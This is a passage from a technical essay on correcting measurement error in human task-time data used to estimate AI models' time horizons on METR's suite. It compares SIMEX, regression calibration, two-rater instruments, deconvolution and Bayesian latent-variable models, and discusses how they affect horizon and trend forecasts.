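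The same ratio shows why the correction brought the different curves closer together. The uncorrected logistic curve for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.59. The corrected horizons imply a slope of 0.77, much closer to the shared slope of 0.84. On private tasks, the corrected and shared slopes are almost identical, at 0.84 and 0.83. Four of the curves produced a 50% horizon. These horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it.

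Three of these four curves needed large corrections, and their agreement is weak evidence because they all use the same noise settings. The shared-slope result is more informative because it hardly depends on those settings. It supports a horizon of seven or eight hours on the full suite, if Opus 4.6 has roughly the same slope as other AI models. But the estimate from the private tasks is between five and six hours, so the choice of tasks now matters more than the choice of curve.

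### How the correction can go wrong

**The assumed error variance may be wrong.** Barry used 1.10 for METR's estimated times, but plausible values run from about 0.8 to 1.7. In an exponential extrapolation, the logarithm of the correction is roughly proportional to the assumed variance, so if nearly all of the correction comes from estimated times, his 36% reduction could be anywhere from 28% to 50%. For 20-hour tasks, the true variance could even lie outside the plausible range.

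**Large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts.** METR's baseline times include more extreme values than a log-normal distribution predicts. With a log standard deviation of 1.05, a researcher would label a 20-minute task as 20 hours only about once in 20,000 estimates. If errors that large are more common, the simulated datasets won't contain enough of them. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) lists normal errors and the right extrapolation curve among the conditions SIMEX needs to remove the bias, even in very large samples. *Nonparametric Simulation Extrapolation for Measurement Error Models* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) offers a version that doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but it needs repeated measurements or a set of accurately measured cases, which METR largely lacks for long tasks.

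**Berkson error may look like classical error.** This is the most serious problem, because the simulated points don't reveal it. In the invented suite, each dose of added noise doubles the four-hour AI model's apparent horizon, so SIMEX halves the uncorrected 8.1 hours to about four, which is correct. Now suppose the errors are Berkson errors of the same size, and the recorded times are as spread out as the true times were before. The uncorrected horizon is then the correct four hours. Each dose of added noise still doubles it, because the added noise is classical whatever the original errors were, so SIMEX wrongly halves it to two hours.

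Zhao proves a similar result for $1/k$, which is below 1 if failure risk rises within a task. With Barry's noise settings and a straight-line extrapolation, SIMEX lowered the median $1/k$ for the leading AI models from 0.52 to 0.43 on version 1.1 of the suite, and from 0.39 to 0.34 on the original. The lower values would strengthen the evidence for a rising risk if the timing errors were classical, but would be overcorrections if the errors were Berkson. In Zhao's example, the overcorrection is 5.5% with the noise of a single baseline and 9.9% with the noise of an estimate. Horizons near the edge of a suite are more vulnerable to this than $1/k$ is, as the halving in the invented suite shows.

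If METR's estimates contain both kinds of error, Opus 4.6's horizon on the full suite should lie between the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes and the original 12 hours.

### Testing SIMEX where the answer is known

The best evidence on how well SIMEX works comes from medical statistics. In *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) compared 23 combinations of correction method and flexible curve on 1,500 simulated datasets. Each dataset had yes-or-no outcomes and classical error in the horizontal variable, with an error variance either half the true variance or equal to it. The five true curves included a straight line, a J-shape and one that leveled off. In the main stages, the teams applying the corrections didn't know the true curves or the error distributions.

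SIMEX did best overall, although the researchers had expected it to do worst. Its most accurate version extrapolated the height of the fitted curve separately at each point, rather than the coefficients. Its average squared error (multiplied by 1,000) was 4.9, compared with 11.2 for the best Bayesian method and 2.0 for the best curve fitted to error-free data. For the curve that leveled off, however, SIMEX was less accurate than regression calibration, which replaces each noisy value with an estimate of the true one. Sedki and colleagues caution that the analyst's choice of noise levels and extrapolation curve can change a SIMEX result.

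This is encouraging for METR, but its problem is harder in two ways. The simulated datasets had at least 2,000 observations, while METR has 228 tasks. Sedki and colleagues also scored each method only on the central 95% of the true values, but the horizons of the strongest AI models depend on tasks at the extreme.

METR could run a similar test on its own suite. It would give each task an invented true time, choose a horizon and slope for an imaginary AI model, and simulate that model's runs. The invented times should be less spread out than the recorded ones, which already contain errors. METR would then add errors to the invented times according to their source, apply SIMEX, and compare the corrected horizon with the one it chose. After a few hundred repetitions, the average corrected horizon would show any remaining bias, and the spread would show how much uncertainty the correction adds.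 METR should then repeat the test with Berkson errors, heavier tails, a wrong noise figure and errors shared within task families, but keep the correction the same. Barry named simulations as one of the next steps for his analysis.

### Other uses in AI evaluation

SIMEX is still rare in AI evaluation. Ivey, Field and Xiao used it on scores from an AI judge in *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026). To find out which features of an interview answer predict its usefulness to a research project, they had GPT-5.4 rate 16,940 answers. Random errors in the ratings could have hidden real effects, so they added noise based on how well the judge agreed with people, then extrapolated back to estimate the results without rating error. Relevance to the research question was still by far the strongest predictor, and clarity still had no detectable effect, but three of the seven features that had been statistically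 significant no longer were.

Although the correction is supposed to strengthen effects, it can weaken some of them when several predictors are related. Noise in the strongest predictor can make the others look more important than they are, and correcting for that noise reduces their apparent importance. The correction is only approximate here because the judge rated features on a scale of 1 to 3, so its errors can't follow a bell curve, and because its agreement with people is an imperfect measure of how noisy it is.

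Outside AI evaluation, *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) applied SIMEX with a quadratic extrapolation to scores computed from people's posts. The correction raised the estimated effect of one score from 0.069 to 0.079.

In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) considered SIMEX for a study of whether better AI models make people use a product more, but chose a simpler correction, dividing the estimated effect by an estimated reliability ratio. In simulated data with a true effect of 1, dividing the uncorrected estimate of 0.876 by a ratio of 0.861 gave 1.017. The correction is approximate because the outcome was yes-or-no, and Tribbia warns that it may overcorrect when the relationship is more strongly curved.

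## Correcting by shrinkage, second measurements and deconvolution

Regression calibration is a simpler correction than SIMEX. The evaluator uses the shrinkage rule to replace each task's recorded length with its expected true length, then refits the capability curve once. This needs no extrapolation, but the evaluator has to specify the distribution of true lengths in the suite.

### Replacing recorded times with expected ones

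The steps are:

1. Take the logarithm $w_i$ of each recorded time and choose an error variance $s_i^2$ according to its source, as Barry did in his note for METR.
2. Estimate the mean $m$ of the true log times by the average of the $w_i$. Estimate their variance $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the $w_i$ minus the average $s_i^2$.
3. Compute each task's reliability ratio, $\kappa_i = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s_i^2)$, and replace $w_i$ with $m + \kappa_i(w_i - m)$.
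4. Refit the capability curve to the new values.
5. For a confidence interval, resample the tasks and repeat every step, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in $m$ and $\sigma^2$.

Take three tasks from the invented suite, where true lengths have a median of 30 minutes and a log standard deviation of 1.8. All three have a recorded time of 24 hours, but from different sources:

| Source of the 24 hours | κ | Typical true length | 80% of such tasks take |
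|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.75 | 9 hours | 2.8 to 29 hours |
| One baseline | 0.84 | 13 hours | 5.2 to 33 hours |
| Four baselines | 0.96 | 20 hours | 12 to 33 hours |

Before the correction, a success on any of these tasks has the same effect on the fitted curve. The correction makes the task with four baselines count as more than twice as long as the task with only an estimate.

The new values depend heavily on the assumptions. If the recorded times are as spread out as before, the first task typically takes 12 hours when the error variance of estimates is 0.8 instead of 1.10, and five hours when it is 1.7. Changing the population median from 30 minutes to four hours gives 15, 18 and 22 hours for the three tasks. Shrinking a long software project towards METR's single-step items, which take people seconds, would make little sense, so an evaluator should at least use a separate $m$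 and $\sigma^2$ for each kind of task.

Regression calibration also shrinks too much if the estimates are already cautious and so have Berkson error, wrongly turning a typical length of 24 hours into nine. METR could check for this by taking the tasks that have both an estimate and a later baseline and fitting a straight line to log baseline time against log estimate. The slope, which shows how far to shrink, should be about 0.75 if the invented suite's classical error is right and about 1 if the estimates are already cautious. Noise in the baselines doesn't bias the slope, because they are on the vertical axis. With 50 pairs spread over the whole range of lengths, the standard error would be about 0.08, small enough to tell 0.75 from 1. However, METR's eight-hour limit and its exclusion of failed attempts cut off the longest baselines, which could make the line too flat even if the estimates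 were perfect.

### The flattening that remains

Regression calibration gives the right slope on average for a straight line, but it is only approximate for a logistic curve because it replaces a range of possible true lengths with one value. The true lengths scatter around that value, so the correction in effect turns classical error into Berkson error, which still flattens a logistic curve.

The formula for the apparent slope shows how much flattening is left. After regression calibration the factor $\kappa$ is gone from the numerator, but the square root remains:

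$$\beta_{\text{RC}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2\tau^2}}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true log lengths among tasks with the same recorded time. If every time in the invented suite is an estimate and the true slope is 0.80, the correction raises the estimated slope from 0.55 to 0.74. With four baselines per task, the corrected slope is 0.79. The approximation is worse for steeper curves, and a true slope of 2 would be estimated as 1.4.

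Regression calibration lowers the stronger AI model's 50% horizon from 8.1 hours to the true value of 4 hours. It also lowers that model's 80% horizon from 39 minutes to 36, which is further from the true value of 42. The uncorrected estimate was closer only because two errors happened to cancel, and regression calibration removes one completely and the other only in part. For the weaker model, the correction raises the 80% horizon from 33 seconds to 91, much closer to the true value of 106.

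If all the tasks have the same noise, an evaluator can undo the remaining flattening by solving the formula for $\beta$. When the task difficulties come from sources with different noise, the evaluator has to use a separate $\tau^2$ for each task in the fit.

### Using one measurement to correct another

A second measurement of every task can replace the assumed noise figure. Suppose two people time the same tasks, and their log times are $w_1 = x + u_1$ and $w_2 = x + u_2$, where $x$ is the task's true log length and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent errors. We can then group the tasks by the second person's time and average the first person's log times within each group. The first person's errors didn't affect the grouping, so they average out, and the group averages differ only because the tasks' true lengths do. Economists call the second measurement an instrument for the first.

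For an average score $y$ that changes in a straight line with log length, the corrected slope is

$$b_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y, w_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(w_1, w_2)}$$

The denominator of the ordinary slope is the variance of $w_1$, which includes the noise. If the two measurements have independent errors, their covariance is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the true log lengths. For a logistic curve, an evaluator can predict $w_1$ from $w_2$ and fit the curve to the predictions. This is regression calibration with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the data, so the same slight flattening remains.

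Independence means that one measurement's error doesn't help predict the other's. If the errors have covariance $c$, the corrected slope is the true slope multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+c)$, which makes it too flat when $c$ is positive. In the invented suite, if half the variance of a single baseline's error were shared by both people, the corrected slope would still be 9% too flat. The instrument's error must also be unrelated to whatever else makes a task hard for AI models. Confusing instructions, for example, could slow down both baseliners and also cause AI models to fail, and a second baseline wouldn't correct for that.

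Two baselines of the same task share other errors. METR's baseliners all lacked context, and Kwa and colleagues think they were also more skilled than the average engineer. These effects don't change the slope if they multiply every completion time by the same factor, but they do if the factor varies from task to task, and a second baseliner with the same background would repeat the error.

An expert's estimate and a timed baseline might therefore make a better pair. For their errors to be independent, the expert has to write the estimate before seeing any baseline for that task or similar ones. METR's estimates don't always meet this condition, since researchers based some of them on similar tasks. The baseliner shouldn't know the estimate either, since a person who expects to need four hours may work at that pace. Both measurements should also refer to the same sort of worker. If the expert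 imagines an employee who knows the code and the baseliner has never seen it, the gap between the estimate and the baseline will vary by task.

The choice of instrument also matters. Suppose the estimates have Berkson error because the researchers were cautious. If the baseline is on the horizontal axis and the estimate is the instrument, the formula still gives the right slope, because only the measurement on the axis needs to have classical error. If the estimate is on the axis and the baseline is the instrument, the formula overcorrects. In the invented suite, a score that really falls by 10 points for each tenfold increase in length would then appear to fall by 15. Calculating the slope both ways is therefore a useful test of whether the estimates contain mainly classical error.

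METR's data allow this only where it is least needed, because the tasks with two measurements are mostly short.

A simpler way to use two measurements is to take their correlation as the reliability ratio. Tribbia got the ratio of 0.861 by correlating each simulated user's mix of tasks in the first seven weeks with their mix in later periods. This method counts real changes in people's habits as error, so it could overcorrect with real users.

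### Two AI raters in a study of wages

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, used AI models as the two raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 job task descriptions from O\*NET from 0 to 100 on how much generative AI could help a person with each task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3,666 of them again. Espinal Maya averaged the scores by occupation and used them to predict wages in 53,837 observations. The coefficient was 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone and 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument.

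The paper presents this 25% rise as exactly what its estimated reliability of 0.88 predicts, but dividing 0.080 by 0.88 gives 0.091, a rise of 14%. A larger problem is that the two raters' errors may not be independent, since both are Anthropic models and presumably learned from much the same data. On 114 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also scored, Haiku's and Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini.

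If all three raters made independent errors, each correlation would be the square root of the product of two reliability ratios. Solving for Haiku's ratio gives

$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.41}{0.31} = 1.02$$

A reliability ratio can't be above 1, and even 1 would mean that Haiku made no errors. That is hard to believe, because one rewording of the question produced a task ranking that correlated at only 0.45 with the original. Errors shared by the two Claude models would explain the numbers. With 114 tasks, the true ratio could still be well below 1, so this result suggests shared errors but doesn't prove them.

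Espinal Maya recommends using raters from the same family because they agree more closely. This seems backwards, because shared errors also make raters agree, and the method can't remove those errors. Raters from different companies would give less precise but more credible results.

The study has one outside check, which concerns another coefficient, an interaction term. Espinal Maya's earlier work with a different instrument estimated it at 0.234. In the new data it was 0.048 before the correction and 0.041 after, so the correction moved it further from the earlier estimate. Espinal Maya suggests that the earlier figure is larger because its instrument also removed biases other than rating error. If so, the comparison can't show that the two-rater correction worked.

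If AI models estimate task lengths, their errors may be correlated with the success of the models under test. For example, a coding task with a well-known solution may look quick to an AI rater and also be easy for the tested models. This correlation would make the curve too steep, and a second AI rater would probably make the same errors. A person's timed attempt is a better instrument, even though a single attempt is noisy.

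### Recovering the distribution of true times

The corrections so far need only the mean and variance of the true lengths, which is enough if their logarithms follow a bell curve. Deconvolution tries to recover the whole distribution, whatever its shape, by removing the spread that noise adds to the recorded times. In the invented suite, for example, noise puts the recorded times of 9% of tasks above eight hours, but only 6% really take that long.

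The mathematics uses characteristic functions, which describe a distribution as a mixture of waves:

$$\varphi_W(t) = E\big[e^{itW}\big]$$

Here $i$ is the square root of −1. The size of $\varphi_W(t)$ shows how strongly the distribution of $W$ contains ripples of frequency $t$. Low frequencies describe its broad shape and high frequencies its fine detail. If $W = X + U$ and the error $U$ is independent of the true value $X$, the characteristic functions multiply, so we can recover the one we want by division:

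$$\varphi_X(t) = \frac{\varphi_W(t)}{\varphi_U(t)}$$

Dividing by $\varphi_U(t)$ amplifies errors at high frequencies, where $\varphi_U(t)$ is very small. For normal noise with standard deviation $s$, $\varphi_U(t) = e^{-s^2t^2/2}$. At $s = 1.05$ and $t = 3$ this is about 1/143, so the division magnifies any error in $\varphi_W(3)$ about 140-fold. On a log scale, a ripple of frequency 3 repeats with every eightfold increase in task length, so we would need this level of detail to see whether a suite has separate clusters of one-hour and eight-hour tasks.

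An estimate of $\varphi_W(t)$ from $n$ tasks has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for 228 tasks. Multiplied by 143, it becomes 9.5, although a characteristic function can never be larger than 1. Better timing helps enormously:

| Source of every recorded time | Magnification at frequency 3 | Tasks needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 143 | 2 million |
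| One baseline | 15 | 24,000 |
| Four baselines | 2 | 390 |

The standard remedy comes from *Deconvolving kernel density estimators*, a 1990 paper by Leonard Stefanski and Raymond Carroll. As Delaigle explains in *Deconvolution kernel density estimation*, they multiply the ratio by a weight that is close to 1 at low frequencies and falls to zero where the data are unreliable. The density of true values at $x$ is then

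$$\hat f_X(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int e^{-itx}\,\frac{\hat\varphi_W(t)\,\varphi_K(ht)}{\varphi_U(t)}\,dt$$

where $\hat\varphi_W$ is the characteristic function computed from the data, $\varphi_K$ is the weight and the bandwidth $h$ sets where it cuts off. A large $h$ gives a stable estimate with little detail, while a small one lets in more detail and more noise.

Accuracy improves very slowly because the cutoff can move outwards only slowly as data accumulate. With normal noise and a moderately smooth true distribution (one with two derivatives), the average squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/(\log n)^2$. To cut it to a quarter, an evaluator has to square the number of tasks, from 228 to about 52,000. Without timing error, about six times as many tasks would be enough. With Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak in the middle instead of a rounded one, it would take about 23 times as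 many. The heavy tails of METR's baseline times don't by themselves make the problem easier, because Cauchy noise also has very heavy tails and belongs to the same difficult class as normal noise.

Delaigle adds that deconvolution often works reasonably well in practice, even with normal noise. The slow rates don't account for the size of the noise, and small errors reduce accuracy much less. The rates are also considerably faster if the true distribution is very smooth and the weight is chosen to suit it.

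#### Capability curves without an assumed shape

*Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables* (Fan and Truong, 1993) extended the method from distributions to regression curves. Applied to AI evaluation, it would estimate an AI model's success rate at each true length as a weighted average of its results, without assuming that the curve is logistic. The weights come from the same division of characteristic functions. Some weights are negative, so the estimated success rate can fall below 0 or above 1.

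Fan and Truong also proved that no other estimator can improve faster across a broad class of problems. Changing the formula therefore won't overcome the slow improvement under normal noise. That would take better measurements or stronger assumptions about the answer.

#### Assuming a smooth distribution

Efron (2016), in *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates*, assumed that the distribution of true values belongs to a flexible family with only a few parameters, then chose the member that best explains the noisy data. The logarithm of the density is a smooth curve, and a penalty keeps it from bending too much. Efron found that this method gives useful estimates from moderately sized samples.

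Koenker (2024), in *Bayesian Deconvolution*, compared Efron's method with two older ones on 1,000 simulated values with normal noise. He measured the area between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, so lower is better. When the true distribution was smooth, Efron's method scored 0.19 and Stefanski and Carroll's 0.57. A method by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which places all the true values at a few points, scored 0.39. When the true values lay at two points, Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method did best with 0.10, followed by Efron's with 0.40 and Stefanski and Carroll's with 0.52. Efron complained that the Stefanski–Carroll method is "too variable in the tails", which is where the long tasks in a task suite lie.

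Even Efron's method can get the shape badly wrong. In *Empirical Bayes Deconvolution*, Narasimhan and Efron simulated 10,000 values with normal noise. Nine in ten had a true value of exactly zero, and the rest were spread around −3. They call their estimate of the spread-out part "not accurate at all". But the ranges they computed from it for individual true values were similar to those from an established procedure. This is encouraging for task times, because correcting a capability curve depends more on the expected length of each task than on the exact shape of the distribution.

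### What a suite of 228 tasks could support

Nobody appears to have published a deconvolution of an AI capability curve. Even Nguyen and Fithian, who fit a flexible curve, use the recorded times uncorrected.

Deconvolution is well established in nutrition research. Researchers want to know people's usual intake of a nutrient, but often have only a 24-hour recall, in which people report what they ate the day before. One day's intake is a noisy measure of usual intake, just as one baseline is a noisy measure of a task's typical length. Delaigle notes that researchers commonly treat the error as additive on a log scale, as METR does with time. *decon*, which describes software for the method, gives the example of long-term saturated fat intake in NHANES-I, a large US health survey that researchers used to study cancer.

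Nutrition researchers can ask the same people again on another day. According to Delaigle, Hall and Meister, repeated measurements usually let researchers recover a distribution or a regression curve without assuming a particular form for it. The difference between two measurements of the same person contains only noise, so researchers can estimate the noise distribution from many such differences. McIntyre and Stefanski (2011), in *Density Estimation with Replicate Heteroscedastic Measurements*, allow the noise to vary from one case to the next, which would suit tasks that are harder to time than others. But their method also needs repeated measurements, and about 66 of METR's 228 tasks have no usable baseline.

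From those 66 tasks, one could estimate the center and overall spread of the true lengths, but little else. Even for a ripple in the distribution that repeats only once per 500-fold increase in length, the estimate would have a typical error of about 0.2. A free-form capability curve for long tasks therefore cannot be estimated from these data.

Efron's method, with about five parameters for the whole suite, looks feasible. METR could use it to estimate the distribution of true times, calculate each task's expected length from that distribution instead of from a bell curve, and then fit the usual logistic curve. The largest changes would probably be in the middle of the range, where there are many tasks. There are far fewer tasks above eight hours, so their expected lengths would still depend mostly on the noise figure and on how quickly the assumed distribution tails off.

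## Correcting with a Bayesian latent-variable model

A Bayesian latent-variable model estimates each task's unknown true time together with the AI models' horizons, whereas regression calibration estimates the true times first and then fits the capability curve. It draws on the baselines, the researchers' estimates and the AI models' own results. The evaluator gives every unknown a prior, a probability distribution over the values that are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. The resulting intervals around each horizon include the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's published intervals leave out.

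### Building the layers

Let $x_i$ be the logarithm of task $i$'s true time. The first layer describes the suite as a whole:

$$x_i \sim N(m, \sigma^2)$$

This means that the true log times follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The evaluator estimates both from the data.

Timed attempts scatter around the true time. The log time of attempt $k$ is

$$w_{ik} = x_i + u_{ik}, \qquad u_{ik} \sim N(0, s_{\text{base}}^2)$$

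The statistical model includes each attempt separately, so a task with four baselines counts for more than a task with one. It can also include failed attempts. If someone runs out of time at eight hours, the model uses the probability that the attempt would have taken longer than that. Suppose one person finishes a task in six hours and two others are still working at METR's eight-hour limit. METR would record six hours. With a log standard deviation of 0.78, the true time that makes all three results most probable is about 12.5 hours. That estimate would be too high if the two people had instead quit because they were bored.

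An expert's estimate usually scatters more widely:

$$g_i = x_i + a + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, s_{\text{est}}^2)$$

The constant $a$ allows for estimates that are too high or too low on average. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modeling tasks, expert estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the work took over 18 hours on average. The expert had imagined someone working efficiently with familiar procedures, while the analysts had to follow other people's rubrics.

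If the estimates are already cautious, the evaluator can reverse this layer so that the true time varies around the estimate, which is Berkson error. METR also takes some task times from quality-assurance tests, and these would need a separate noise level.

The next two layers connect human time to AI results:

$$d_i = x_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, \sigma_{\text{diff}}^2)$$

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta(\theta_j - d_i)$$

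Here $d_i$ is task $i$'s difficulty for AI models, in units of log human time, and $e_i$ is the real difference in difficulty between this task and an average task of the same length. $P_{ij}$ is AI model $j$'s chance of success on task $i$, and $\theta_j$ is the model's ability. Since ability is on the same scale as difficulty, $e^{\theta_j}$ is the model's 50% horizon.

The last layer is optional and describes progress over time:

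$$\theta_j = c + r D_j + \eta_j$$

$D_j$ is the release date, $r$ is the growth rate, and $\eta_j$ allows an AI model to be better or worse than others released at the same time. The doubling time is $\log 2 / r$.

Nguyen and Fithian use a richer version of the difficulty layer, all of which an evaluator could adopt. They replace the straight line in log time with a flexible curve, add a residual that all tasks in a family share, and let the size of both residuals vary with task length. However, neither their paper nor Zhao's, both from late 2026, treats the true time as latent. Nguyen and Fithian use the recorded time as the input to their curve, and Zhao takes each task's human time as given.

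### How AI results revise a human time

Suppose a researcher has estimated that a task in the invented suite takes 20 hours. The shrinkage rule gives it a typical true time of 7.8 hours. If AI models with a one-hour horizon succeed on the task half the time, it is as hard for AI as an average one-hour task. It may be a long task that happens to suit AI models, or the 20-hour estimate may be wrong.

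The posterior mean weighs the two explanations. If there is no systematic bias and the AI results determine $d_i$ exactly, it is

$$\hat x_i = \frac{m/\sigma^2 + g_i/s_{\text{est}}^2 + d_i/\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s_{\text{est}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2}$$

Each piece of evidence counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. For a task with baselines, the average log baseline time replaces $g_i$, and $s_{\text{base}}^2/n$ replaces $s_{\text{est}}^2$. With $\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2 = 2$, the results are:

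| Source of the 20 hours | Typical true time, without AI results | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 7.8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| One baseline | 11 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Four baselines | 17 hours | 14 hours |

AI results therefore change a doubtful time much more than a well-measured one. The size of the change also depends on $\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2$. If this variance were 0.5 instead of 2, difficulty for AI would be a better guide to human time, and the estimated task's time would drop to 2.2 hours.

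In practice $d_i$ is uncertain, and repeated runs reduce the uncertainty less than the same number of independent runs would. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, six runs by one AI model would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent runs. A statistical model that treated them as six independent runs would understate the uncertainty in $d_i$ and revise the human time too far. Nguyen and Fithian guard against this by modeling the correlation between runs.

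### When the revision becomes circular

An evaluator can legitimately lower the estimate of a task's human time when AI models complete it, if they learn the relationship between human time and AI difficulty from tasks that people were timed on and use each AI result only once.

Blocking this flow of information would flatten the slope again. If an evaluator draws possible true times from the timing data alone, fits a line to each set of draws and averages the slopes, the average is $\kappa$ times the true slope, the same as with no correction. The drawn times are as spread out as the true ones, but part of each draw is random and unrelated to how the AI models did.

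The opposite mistake is to fit METR's ordinary curve to the revised times. This uses the AI results twice, because the revision already shortened the times for tasks that AI models completed and lengthened those for tasks they failed. The curve therefore comes out too steep.

Another problem arises where no tasks have been timed, and METR's suite has almost no timed tasks above eight hours. If a new AI model completes many tasks estimated at 20 hours, it may be unusually good at long tasks, or the tasks may be shorter than estimated. The statistical model can separate these explanations only by extrapolating from shorter tasks, so a real advance on long tasks could look like a set of bad estimates.

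The trend layer can make this worse. If it assumes steady exponential growth, it pulls the estimated ability of an AI model that is ahead of the trend back towards the line. To fit that model's successes, the posterior then lowers the estimated lengths of the long tasks the model completed, which makes growth look steadier than it was. An evaluator should estimate the human times with and without the trend layer and check whether the estimates for long tasks change.

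*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in using AI results to infer human times. It estimates task difficulties from AI results on several benchmarks and fits a line between difficulty and log human time on METR's original 170 tasks. The line accounts for 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The paper then uses the line to assign human times to tasks in other benchmarks, which could be useful where nobody can afford to time people on the tasks.

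The same procedure gives a doubling time of about six months. This isn't very independent support for METR's trend, though Liu and colleagues present it as independent. The conversion into hours comes from METR's tasks and times, and their theoretical argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The inferred times also can't be used to test whether AI success falls with human time, since the method assigns longer times to the tasks on which AI models do worse.

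### Why one recorded time per task isn't enough

The layers separate timing noise from real differences in difficulty on paper, but the data may not. Suppose every task has one recorded time, and many AI models have attempted it, so that we know its difficulty for AI precisely. AI results give that difficulty in log-odds, which is $\beta d_i$ rather than $d_i$. If everything follows a bell curve, all the information about the spread of the tasks is in three quantities:

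$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \sigma^2 + s^2$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, \beta d) = \beta\sigma^2$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\beta d) = \beta^2(\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{diff}}^2)$$

There are four unknowns: the spread of true times $\sigma^2$, the timing noise $s^2$, the real differences in difficulty $\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2$ and the slope $\beta$. Three equations can't determine them. In the invented suite, for example, both of these accounts give exactly the same data:

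| | Recorded times are exact | Recorded times are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation of timing noise | 0 | 1.05 |
| Typical difference in difficulty at the same true length | factor of 4.7 | factor of 2.0 |
| Slope | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Stronger AI model's 50% horizon | 8.1 hours | 4 hours |

The first account uses the factor that Moss estimated for METR's suite by treating the recorded times as exact. In the second, timing noise explains much of the scatter, so the tasks differ less and the horizon is half as long. More AI models, more runs or more tasks would measure the three quantities more precisely, but they wouldn't provide a fourth equation. (If the true times don't follow a bell curve, their exact shape can help in principle, but 228 tasks reveal little about it.)

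The prior on the timing noise therefore determines the horizon estimate. A prior concentrated near zero gives a horizon of about eight hours, while one concentrated near 1.05 gives about four, and both posteriors may look precise.

A second baseline of each task distinguishes the two accounts. If two people's errors are independent, the covariance of their log times is $\sigma^2$, which is 4.34 in the first account and 3.24 in the second. The difference between their times on the same task doesn't depend on AI models, so it reflects only timing noise. It therefore gives us $s^2$, from which the other three unknowns follow.

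METR's data have enough repeated baselines to estimate both noise figures for short tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1 with times based on human baselines. The evaluator can estimate $s_{\text{base}}$ from the tasks with several baselines and $s_{\text{est}}$ from those that also have an earlier estimate. The statistical model can then apply $s_{\text{est}}$ to the roughly 66 tasks with only an estimate. Estimates for the 26 long tasks among these may be noisier, but a separate noise figure for them would come mostly from the prior.

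### Four trends that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used the difficulty, success and trend layers but treated the recorded times as exact. Moss also gave each task its own slope, as is usual in IRT. The data were from version 1.1 of METR's suite and ended with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Moss compared four shapes for the growth of log ability. A straight line means horizons grow exponentially, and a quadratic makes them accelerate. A power law can bend either way, while a saturating curve eventually levels off. Moss scored each shape on how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and all four shapes had a Brier score of 0.067.

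With the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The shapes agree about the past but give very different dates for long horizons. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals:

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
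| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could fully automate coding. Replacing the straight-line trend with a quadratic one brings that date forward by two and a half years, although the data give almost no reason to prefer either. Forecast dates also depend on which 80% horizon is used. Under the straight-line trend, the typical horizon would reach one month in February 2029, and the marginal horizon in October 2030.

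Moss also tried a trend in which horizons become infinite on a certain date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained no information about it.

Kwa objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the trends to all the data, their scores differed by only about three points. But the scores are similar partly because all the smooth trends fit a visible kink in the early data poorly.

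Moss warned that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as known, and thought this "could be a big deal". Timing error could also affect the comparison of shapes. If task times are overestimated more for longer tasks, steady exponential growth will look as if it is accelerating. The data may therefore contain even less information about the shape than Moss's intervals suggest. AI coding tools chose all the priors in the analysis, and Moss didn't test how much the results depended on those priors.

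### Adding a layer for human times

Barry, a statistician who works with METR, described his own Bayesian version in a reply to Moss. It handled estimate-only tasks separately, because he regards them as having "another layer of noise", and used only the baselined tasks to calculate horizons.

For recent leading AI models, Barry's 80% horizons were about twice METR's. We would expect a difference in this direction if timing noise had made METR's curves too shallow. But his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, whereas correcting for classical error should lower them for the strongest AI models. Barry thought his selection of data explained part of the increase. His results therefore don't isolate the effect of timing noise.

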